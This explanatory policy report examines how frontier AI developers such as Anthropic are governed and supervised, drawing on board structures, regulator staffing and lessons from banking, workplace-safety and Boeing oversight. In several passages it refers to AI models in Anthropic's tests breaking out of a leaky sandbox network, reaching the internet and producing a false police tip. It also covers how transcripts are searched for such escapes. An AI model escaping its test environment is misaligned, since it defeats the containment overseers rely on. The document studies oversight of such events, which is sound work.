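Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. It sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Selling that much stock would normally expose a board to investors who want faster growth. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how the company tried to prevent this:

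- The Trust holds a special share that elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- The seven founders hold another special share, with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- Employees hold shares that vote only on a few specified matters.
- Members of the public buy ordinary shares, with one vote each.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock was for sale. Anthropic's founders have less power than Zuckerberg because they do not elect most of the board. Still, under both arrangements, outside investors can't force a cautious company to hurry or a reckless one to slow down.

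The Trust's power is less direct than it may seem. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. But the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the original design also gives trustees advance notice of certain major board actions. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't determine exactly what the Trust could stop. Its surest way to influence a release is to appoint directors who would postpone a dangerous one.

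The Trust does not always use even that power in full. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), one of the four board seats it fills was empty on 7 October 2026. The Trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority, and the company's rules let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

According to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can also overrule the Trust. This protects the company if the trustees behave foolishly. But the trustees are supposed to be able to act when the founders are wrong, and the founders could then appeal for support to employees who own a great deal of Anthropic stock. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

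In October the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026)). Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company regularly has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough to sell a product. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would depend on others to tell them whether a sandbox test was any good.

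It isn't clear that a dangerous release would be brought to Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for the board to decide such questions. Anthropic's directors could take over the decision at any time, but they might have to establish their authority during a dispute, whereas OpenAI's committee already has a written power to halt a release.

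### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The decision was hard to challenge legally because the non-profit board controlled the business and no shareholder could vote the directors out.

Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

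The episode does not prove that a board cannot restrain an AI company over safety, though people often cite it as proof. Fortune reports that safety concerns played some part in the dismissal, but a later independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns. The directors also gave staff almost no explanation, which made it easy to suspect a personal quarrel. Publishing evidence that a model was dangerous and postponing its release by six weeks would ask employees to accept much less than the dismissal did.

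The episode shows that a board's legal power is of little use if employees refuse to accept its decision. An AI developer's value lies largely in a few hundred researchers whom any rival would hire the next day. If the directors had stood by their decision and lost those people, they would have controlled an almost empty company while the researchers built similar models at Microsoft under a different board.

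If executives ignored a warning and the board overruled them, researchers who cared about safety might support the board by threatening to leave unless the executives complied. That is one reason for a board to explain itself to staff early and build some trust before it needs their support.

### What a board can do that others can't

The best argument for relying on boards is that they control the causes of unsafe behaviour as well as the results. An auditor can report that a sandbox leaks, and a supervisor can order a repair. A board can ask why the sandbox leaked and find that the chief executive rewards managers for early launches. It can then change the bonuses, move engineers from products to security, or replace the chief executive. Most regulators would struggle to order any of these changes, although bank examiners can have managers replaced, as Julie Andersen Hill pointed out.

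A board can also act without proving that anyone broke a rule. Directors who are merely uneasy about a model can postpone its release, while a government official would have to give reasons and perhaps defend them in court.

Directors usually learn about problems late, and from the people who caused them. For example, directors who relied on Anthropic's first account of its break-ins could have funded the wrong fix in good faith. Internal auditors who report directly to directors would help, as would outside evaluators with a right to address the board.

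Boards also meet too rarely to supervise tests as they happen. A board might meet every two months, while a test run that ends in a break-in may last only hours. Directors therefore have to decide in advance what should happen. For example, a board could resolve that nobody may start a hacking test until someone outside the test team has checked the network, and that any model that unexpectedly reaches the internet stays unreleased until the committee has met. Executives would then need the directors' permission to continue, so the directors wouldn't have to discover a problem in time to stop them.

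Such a rule is easy to write and deals with much of the problem of information, but it does not solve the problem of control. A founder with most of the votes can appoint directors who repeal it, and at Meta or SpaceX the directors have almost no practical power to remove the chief executive. Founder control can sometimes help safety, since a founder who wants to postpone a launch can ignore impatient investors, but safety then depends on the founder's judgement rather than on the board.

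### Would personal liability help?

Boards and executives might respond faster to a warning if they could lose their own money or careers by ignoring it. Delaware moved slightly in this direction in 2023, when its Court of Chancery held in a case about McDonald's that executives, as well as directors, owe a duty of oversight. Executives must therefore report red flags in their own area to their superiors. But shareholders who sue to enforce that duty must meet the same demanding standard, and they usually sue after a disaster.

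Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators have had to approve each senior manager of a bank since 2016, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. It does not have to prove bad faith or wait for shareholders to lose money.

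One case closely resembles Anthropic's. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customer accounts to a new computer system that a sister company had built and would run. The system failed, and many customers could not get at their money. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. An equivalent rule for AI might have made one named executive responsible for checking the network that Irregular had built for Anthropic's tests.

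The regime might also change how executives treat their staff. When two employees warn in writing that nobody is properly monitoring a model, their email becomes evidence that the responsible manager knew. In the first notable penalty under the regime, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint.

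The evidence that this improves behaviour is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, the great majority of firms said the regime had changed individual behaviour for the better, but firms have good reason to tell their regulator that. There have been few penalties, and the one against Abarca came five years after the failure. Fines of that size would mean little to AI executives with shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban from working at any frontier developer would worry them much more.

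The threat of punishment also has drawbacks. Managers may avoid putting doubts in writing, or spend their time compiling proof that they took reasonable steps. Good candidates may refuse to run safety if they would be blamed for a more powerful colleague's decisions. Lawmakers could make that less likely by assigning responsibility for release decisions to the chief executive, who already makes them at OpenAI.

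Personal liability on the British model also requires a regulator that can approve managers, read emails and decide what steps were reasonable, even at a company whose founder controls the board. A developer could copy the statements of responsibility now, and probably should, since confusion between Anthropic and Irregular left a network open for months. But executives would have much less to fear if only their own colleagues could punish a breach.

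## How many supervisors AI developers have, and what the ratio measures

Approving managers, reading their emails and judging whether they took reasonable steps all require staff, and few officials anywhere do this work for AI. A supervisory ratio measures the shortage by comparing the number of a regulator's staff with the firms, employees or activity it oversees. The same agency can look well staffed or far too small, depending on which of these the ratio uses.

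### Who works where

CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency with no regulatory role. CAISSI and four other public bodies do most of the official work on frontier AI in the United States and Europe.

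| Body | Staff | As of | What the staff can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Probably 20 to 45, estimated from its budget | 2026 | Test models that companies volunteer |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams | 2026 | Test models and advise the government |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in the whole office, only some of whom work on general-purpose models | 2025 | Demand documents, evaluate models and require changes |
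| California | No fixed number; the emergency services office receives incident reports | 2026 | The attorney general can sue |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Law takes effect in January 2027 | The attorney general can sue |

The CAISI figure is an estimate because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* does not list the unit's staff separately. It lists 93 positions for all of NIST's AI work in 2026, equal to 82 full-time employees. IFP, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so the funding would pay for 43 people if all of it went to staff. NIST's request for more staff comes to about $640,000 per full-time post because it includes computing, equipment and contracts. At that rate, $15 million would support 23 people.

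UK AISI counts its 100 or more technical staff separately from its other teams. CAISI's staff seem to be mostly technical too. NIST wants to add 34 posts, 31 for specialists and managers and three for support. The EU's total includes lawyers, economists and administrators as well as engineers.

Most of the known technical staff work for the two bodies that cannot order a company to do anything. A lawyer in California's attorney general's office can take a developer to court but may not know that its sandbox is faulty. Adding up the table's rows would hide this separation between technical knowledge and legal power.

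Developers' head counts need similar care. Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024 and Meta more than 70,000, but most of them did not work on frontier models. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has grown several-fold since. A regulator would want to know how many people train, test and secure frontier models, but companies do not usually publish that number.

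### The condition of CAISSI

A head count is also useful only if the people counted can do their work. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, reported that CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

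In April, the White House removed Collin Burns as director of CAISI four days after he took the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Since then, the director of NIST has also been acting head of CAISI.

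The halt to publication seems to have started in June. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that month about reports that officials had told the unit to stop releasing its findings, and asked that it be allowed to publish where possible. Some findings still came out at first. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited a July assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by the unit and its British counterpart. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, published in mid-June. Both reports are useful, but neither covers the American companies that signed the accord.

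This is a serious loss by the government's own standard, because NIST measures the unit's performance in its budget by the number of evaluation reports the unit publishes. It forecasts four in 2027 without extra money and eight with it. Secret findings may still help the developer fix a fault, but customers, outside auditors and Congress learn nothing from them.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

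There is a reasonable case for the move, because testers who sit closer to the people making decisions might have more influence. Transformer reports that the unit apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable days before the government forced them offline, and that its work had little influence on that decision. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, which would be hard for anyone to detect when the unit reports to the White House and publishes little. Publishing the findings would answer much of that worry, because outsiders could compare them with what the government did.

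CAISSI is also short of money. The Associated Press gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer calculates that the British budget is almost six times as large. The two figures agree fairly well if the American total includes $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million government loan. They imply that the British institute spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

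### Per company, per employee or per release

A hypothetical agency has 60 reviewers for six developers, which together employ 12,000 people on frontier models. That is ten reviewers per developer, enough to keep a team in each one's offices, but only one for every 200 of those employees, which sounds thin.

Neither ratio tells anyone whether the reviewers can finish their work. If a full review takes 40 staff-weeks and each reviewer works 44 weeks a year, the agency can complete

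60 × 44 ÷ 40 = 66 reviews a year.

If the six developers release 48 models and major updates a year, the agency can review them all and still have time for unexpected work. If they release 96, it can review only 69% of them, leaving 30 unreviewed. In both cases, the agency has ten reviewers for each company and one for every 200 employees.

Forty staff-weeks is a reasonable figure, since METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about 28 and covered only one question at one company. Quicker tests are possible. Fortune (2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly 16 a year since its founding in 2023, but many were probably much narrower than a review of a whole release.

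The number of releases could plausibly double, given METR's estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up. The number of employees is also a poor denominator because AI does a growing share of the work. A developer whose models write most of its code can run many more experiments without hiring anyone, so the ratio of reviewers to employees would stay the same while the reviewers fell further behind.

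Counting releases also leaves out accidents during testing, such as the 2026 break-ins. To cover those, the agency would also have to count tests and training runs, which far outnumber releases. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered 141,006 test runs.

The choice of denominator matters just as much when comparing budgets. Britain spends six to eight times as much as the United States on its institute. But IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year, 57 times CAISI's current $15 million, to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. IFP estimates that CAISI needs much less, $84 million, because the cost of testing a model does not rise with a country's budget.

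CAISSI's 20 to 45 people would amount to three to eight for each of the six companies that signed the accord. Even this overstates the unit's capacity to supervise them, because it has other work. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* mentions 17 tasks under the administration's AI plan, including voluntary standards and analysis of foreign competition. A fair ratio would count only the hours staff spend on the six companies.

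### When a fine is enough

A regulator does not have to inspect everything if companies expect to pay heavily when it catches them. Tax authorities audit a small share of returns, and most people still file. A company that cares only about money will gain from complying when

chance of detection × penalty > what it saves by not complying.

If skipping a precaution saves $50 million and the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty has to be more than $1 billion to deter this. If the agency with 60 reviewers examines 69% of releases and notices the missing precaution in half of its reviews, the chance of detection rises to about 34%, and a penalty of about $145 million would be enough. Hiring reviewers and raising fines are therefore partly interchangeable, and raising fines costs the government much less.

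Fines have to be large enough to deter developers, though. The highest penalty in Illinois's law is $3 million, so a developer that saved $50 million by breaking the law would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Hiring more officials would not change that. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost is $75 million, which would outweigh the $50 million saved and deter the developer if it believed the Commission would impose the maximum.

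The formula also assumes that somebody weighed the costs and decided to skip the precaution. Anthropic's July incidents instead began with a misunderstanding between two companies about a network. The threat of a fine might have persuaded someone to check the connection, but it cannot deter a violation nobody knows about.

Irreversible harm is a more basic problem for deterrence. Even with the threat of punishment, some companies will break the rule because they are impatient or underestimate the risk of getting caught, and they can only be punished afterwards. This works tolerably well for accounting fraud, where investors may recover some of their money and other companies learn from the punishment. But if a model helps somebody release a deadly pathogen, a fine cannot reverse the deaths. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, so raising the penalty from $10 billion to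 $100 billion might not deter it any further.

Protection against such harm depends on how many of the dangerous steps a competent person examines before the company takes them. This does not necessarily require a huge staff. An agency that can review 66 of 96 releases could safely skip the other 30 if they were minor updates and it could identify them as such. It would need reliable early information about what each developer was building, and the power to make a developer wait.

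### Pay and recruitment

One excellent reviewer may find a flaw that ten ordinary ones would miss, so a ratio means little without some idea of how good the reviewers are. Under NIST's request for 2027, AI scientists would earn $143,913 or $169,279, depending on grade. IFP assumes an average of $195,200 and thinks senior researchers would need more than the usual federal ceiling. Frontier developers can offer far more, especially in shares.

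Better pay would cost little compared with the rest of the budget. The 34 salaries in NIST's request total just under $5 million a year, out of a $16 million increase, and much of the remainder is for research contracts, outside services and equipment. Doubling every salary would add about $5 million. Pay would still be below what the best people could get elsewhere, but some experts will accept less to do important work, and fewer would have to make a very large sacrifice.

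The request would raise CAISSI's budget from $11 million to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a paper for a July hearing. Kratsios has told Representative Obernolte that the unit "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI has also asked for more funding for it. But a House bill to write the unit into law could authorise only $20 million, because a procedural rule blocked amendments that would have authorised more, according to Transformer.

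Money would not remove every obstacle to hiring. CAISSI employs only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers who work in the United States, and it expects staff to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. On 30 September its careers page listed six teams, and none was hiring. Burns's removal may also have discouraged other candidates. Experience at a frontier developer is among the best qualifications for this work, but anyone who leaves a well-paid job there for the government would now have to wonder whether that experience might get them dismissed.

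A small unit can also lose much of its expertise when one person leaves. Transformer singled out Paul Christiano, then the unit's head of AI safety, in its account of the unit's talent. He joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation in September.

### Access and borrowed expertise

Britain's institute appears to get more done than CAISI, its American counterpart, and not only because it is bigger. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This suggests a difference but doesn't prove one, because American findings may be classified and the developers decide what to publish. The British institute also has roughly twice as much money per employee as CAISI, and its staff have close links with the intelligence services and the prime minister's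 office.

Good access can save a reviewer weeks. According to NIST (2026), developers often give the American unit versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model is able to do without having to get around its safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. All of this is voluntary, so a developer that disliked the results could send its next model late or with its safeguards on, and the same number of testers would learn much less.

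CAISSI's head count leaves out the experts from other agencies who take part in its evaluations through a task force on AI and national security. Private companies also help. In October the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). This is a sensible way for a small staff to get a specialised test built, but it means the government is relying on a company in which Meta, one of the accord's signatories, bought a 49% stake in 2025.

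### Supervisors with AI tools

AI might increase what one official can examine more than better pay or access would. Anthropic's second search for break-ins covered about 481 million transcripts. A person who read one a minute, 40 hours a week for 44 weeks, would get through about 106,000 in a year. At that rate, the hypothetical agency's 60 reviewers would need 76 years to read them all, and a minute is far too short to review a test that ran all night. Anthropic's automated first pass reduced the set to 9.2 million transcripts, which the same reviewers could read in about 17 months.

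UK AISI has already released one such tool, Transect, which is free software that helps an evaluator follow what an AI agent did, choose which parts to examine closely, and check an interpretation against the original transcript. The last step matters because an official who wants to order a repair should be able to point to the evidence, not just a computer's summary of it.

It is hard to know what the software has missed, as Anthropic's first search showed. A supervisor that searched a developer's records with the developer's own model would have another reason to worry, because the model might share the blind spot that caused the problem.

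Reading a random sample of the transcripts that the software passed over would help somewhat. One reviewer could read 10,000 of them in about a month at the same unrealistic pace. If none contained a problem, the reviewer could be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 10,000 of the rest did. But with more than 470 million transcripts, up to about 140,000 could still be bad, and Anthropic's four known break-ins involved only seven test runs. Sampling can therefore expose a search tool that often misses problems, but it will probably miss a handful of very dangerous events. To catch those, a supervisor would do better with network alarms and people who check that the alarms work.

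## What other industries show about having more or fewer regulators

No government has supervised AI developers long enough for anyone to measure whether more officials would reduce accidents. But banks, factories and aircraft makers have had inspectors for decades, and a few changes in the number of inspectors or their methods come close to a fair test.

Counting regulators can be badly misleading, because regulators go where they expect trouble. American bank examiners more than double the frequency and length of their visits as a bank approaches failure, so someone comparing examiner numbers with bank failures might conclude that examiners cause the failures. A fair test needs supervision to change for a reason unrelated to how risky the companies are.

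### A supervisor that lost its staff

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent mainly to American home buyers. The Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised the thrifts in five southern states. Texas had lobbied since the 1950s to move that office to Dallas, and it succeeded in 1983, after Arkansas's politicians had lost influence in Congress. The official reason for the move was better transport links.

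According to Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), the office moved within months and offered its staff little help with relocating, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including the chief. Nearly all who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

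The two economists treated the move as a natural experiment, an event that changes one group's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere in the country, before and after the move. All were subject to the same federal rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation.

Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the district and held steady nationally. That understates the change, because many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. By the end of 1985, risky property investments made up about 7 percentage points more of the assets of the district's thrifts than they otherwise would have. The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, rose slightly, but only because they made more use of accounting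 items such as goodwill. Without those items, capital fell by about 1% of assets, at a time when the average thrift's reported capital was only about 3.5% of assets.

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the extra risk raised the odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 additional failures that cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. These figures are rough because they were calculated from the riskier investments, not from a direct count of failures. Failures in the district also cost more, partly because insolvent thrifts stayed open longer.

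The oil boom and bust in Texas is unlikely to explain all of the extra risk, because thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the district faced the same local economy under other supervisors, and their lending did not change in this way. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), the published version of the study, reports the same pattern of risky lending, fast growth and costly failures.

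In early 1986 the other eleven districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. These visiting staff knew almost nothing about the individual thrifts, yet the growth in risk-taking stopped when they arrived. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

The employees who resigned in 1983 were supervisors, who judged whether loans and managers were any good and could go to a thrift's directors and demand changes. The district also had separate examiners, who went through the thrifts' accounts but could not question the value of a loan or ask for a correction. Most of them stayed, although the move disrupted their work. The episode is therefore better evidence about losing officials with judgement and authority than about losing inspectors in general.

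The thrift case is also weak evidence about how much an AI agency with 20 staff would gain from having 40, because supervision in the district nearly disappeared. Federal insurance also gave depositors little reason to care how their thrift invested, which made supervisors unusually important. But the case resembles AI rather closely in that supervision nearly disappeared just as companies were trying unfamiliar and dangerous things. Congress had recently let thrifts into kinds of lending that most of their managers did not understand.

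Other banking research mostly agrees. *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, found that banks lent more and took more risk after their supervisor's local office closed, and that they failed more often in the 2008–09 crisis. Nearby supervisors seem to have made banks recognise losses sooner and limited large payouts to shareholders. *Bank Supervision*, a 2020 review of the field by Hirtle and Kovner, concluded that more intensive supervision reduces risk-taking, but that researchers agree less about its costs. But Kandrac and Schlusche cite a 2014 study by Agarwal and colleagues that found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient they were.

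### Safety inspections chosen by lottery

The studies of thrifts and banks concern the loss of a supervisor. Research on workplace safety asks what one more inspection achieves.

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) told Congress about a study in which he, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar ones. They found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and that the benefit appeared to last at least five years.

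The researchers used insurance claims to count injuries, because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, and a firm with better logs appears to have more accidents. Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspections closed firms or reduced employment. The estimate for jobs is fairly precise, but the effect on sales could have been anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, rates its causal evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms could have been chosen and had to pick the comparison group themselves.

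A larger federal study avoided that problem. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect, and the same three researchers had records for 13,251 of these workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the study, reports that inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over roughly four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong.

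The researchers' own paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a higher estimate, a reduction of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the gap probably arises because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes inspections look less useful than they are. The researchers tried to adjust for this, but the foundation did not. Even on the foundation's figure of 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, based on $3,400 per inspection and not counting what employers spent on repairs.

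Ordinary inspections therefore seem to help, though an improvement of 4% or 9% leaves most of the problem in place. The figures also leave out any firm that became safer just because an inspector might come, which could be a large part of the benefit.

How thoroughly inspectors investigate may matter more than whether they visit. RAND, a research organisation, studied a Californian rule that requires employers to have an injury prevention programme. According to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine, inspectors often only read the employer's written document, and the rule had little effect. Where inspectors investigated further and found that the employer had failed to train workers or deal with hazards, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. They cited such failures in only about 5% of inspections.

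That comparison wasn't randomized, and some of those workplaces may have had an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. Still, it is a warning for any AI law that has officials or auditors mainly check a developer's published safety plan.

### More inspections and almost the same pollution

In the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists had tested a new way of paying private auditors, researchers also ran an experiment on the government's own inspectors. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes how they randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting factories to receive extra inspections and left the other 479 as they were. Each factory in the first group was to get one inspection at the start of the year and then had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three a year. The state's pollution board had ample powers, since it could close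 a factory, cut off its electricity and water, or make it install equipment.

Inspections doubled, but the factories' compliance improved only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, attribute this to where the extra inspections went. The board had always chosen its own targets, and might visit the factories it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year, while half of all factories got less than one visit a year. The researchers assigned the extra visits at random, so most went to factories that were not extreme polluters.

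If five factories in a hundred were extreme polluters, ten random visits would have only about a 40% chance of finding even one. Officials who knew the area might find three with the same ten visits. These numbers are invented, but Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the board's behaviour that an inspection the board chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also concluded that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would have cut emissions further.

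Discretion makes favouritism possible, because an official who chooses whom to inspect can leave a friend alone. A fixed schedule prevents that, which is one reason legislators like them. In Gujarat the board evidently gained more from local knowledge than it lost through any favouritism, but that needn't be true everywhere.

Regulators can also improve on officials' instincts about where to inspect. OSHA tends to inspect workplaces with bad records, but those are not always the most dangerous now, or the ones where a visit would change the most. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), by the same three researchers, argues that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by using software to predict where inspections would do the most good. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of workplaces each year, so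 choosing the right ones could help as much as doubling the staff.

A supervisor of AI developers would have only a handful of companies to watch and could visit them all, but it would have to choose which of their tests to examine. An official who read a random hundred of the test runs that Anthropic first searched for break-ins would almost certainly have found none. An expert might have gone straight to the hacking tests that ran on another firm's network, but would probably have skipped the harmless-looking exercise in inventing tasks that led to the false police tip. A sensible supervisor would follow its suspicions most of the time and check some tests at random to find what those suspicions miss.

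### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but the agency has never had enough engineers to check every part. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, who greatly outnumbered the officials in the FAA office that oversaw them. The FAA concentrated on whatever was new or especially important to safety.

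The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system, and the plane entered service in 2017. In both fatal crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The crashes later led shareholders to sue Boeing's directors.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The majority party's staff wrote the report, but its main criticisms are specific enough to check.

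According to Good Morning America, the report found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, and had played down the idea that it was a new system to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training. More FAA officials would have helped only if some of them had looked at MCAS anyway. A regulator that relies on the company to say which parts are dangerous will assign its staff according to the company's classification.

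Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) relays the House finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". In those cases the FAA had enough people to find the problem, and hiring another engineer would not have stopped managers from overruling them.

Critics also blamed the conflict of interest in having Boeing's employees check Boeing's work. Stephen Dickson, who then led the FAA, told Congress that the certification system was not broken but conceded that it could improve. His position is defensible because airliners had become extremely safe during the decades when the FAA delegated much of this work. Delegation can work when the employees doing the checks feel free to report problems.

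Years later it was still unclear whether they did. Congress had ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, and the panel conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its report, which the FAA published, describes a disconnect on safety between senior management and the rest of the company. Some delegates doubted that Boeing's reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

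The lesson applies mainly to AI proposals in which private evaluators or a developer's own staff do most of the checking and a few officials oversee them. Those officials need to decide for themselves which parts of the work are dangerous, and to hear from the checkers without going through the company's managers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and it failed the next morning.

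The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of the bank. It listed first among the causes the failure of the bank's directors and managers to manage its risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the weaknesses they did identify.

The full review counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the time of the failure, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had started work in August 2022 on an informal agreement requiring the bank to deal with some of its weaknesses. They had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

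The Federal Reserve had the power to act much faster, and the review attributes part of the delay to a change in policy. Senior officials had wanted a lighter approach, and staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more proof before drawing a conclusion. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, describes this passage of the review as among the most interesting and the most nebulous. The blogger presumably called it nebulous because the effect of such a change is hard to measure, and it does not show up in the number of supervisors.

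Staffing may have played a part. According to the review, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banks' assets grew by 37%. A larger team might have understood the bank's position sooner, but it would have added to a list of faults that nobody was making the bank fix.

American bank supervision has since moved back towards the lighter approach. Slides by Columbia SIPA (2026), a school of public policy, describe higher thresholds for issuing formal findings and a greater emphasis on resolving problems informally. Supporters say this lets supervisors concentrate on serious financial risks, which is a fair aim, since a list of 31 findings may hide the two that matter. But the slides cite research showing that supervision works best when supervisors act early, and that delay makes failures worse. Columbia SIPA also warns that regulators are cutting back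 on examinations that compare several banks, which are good at exposing outliers.

### Haldane's ratios

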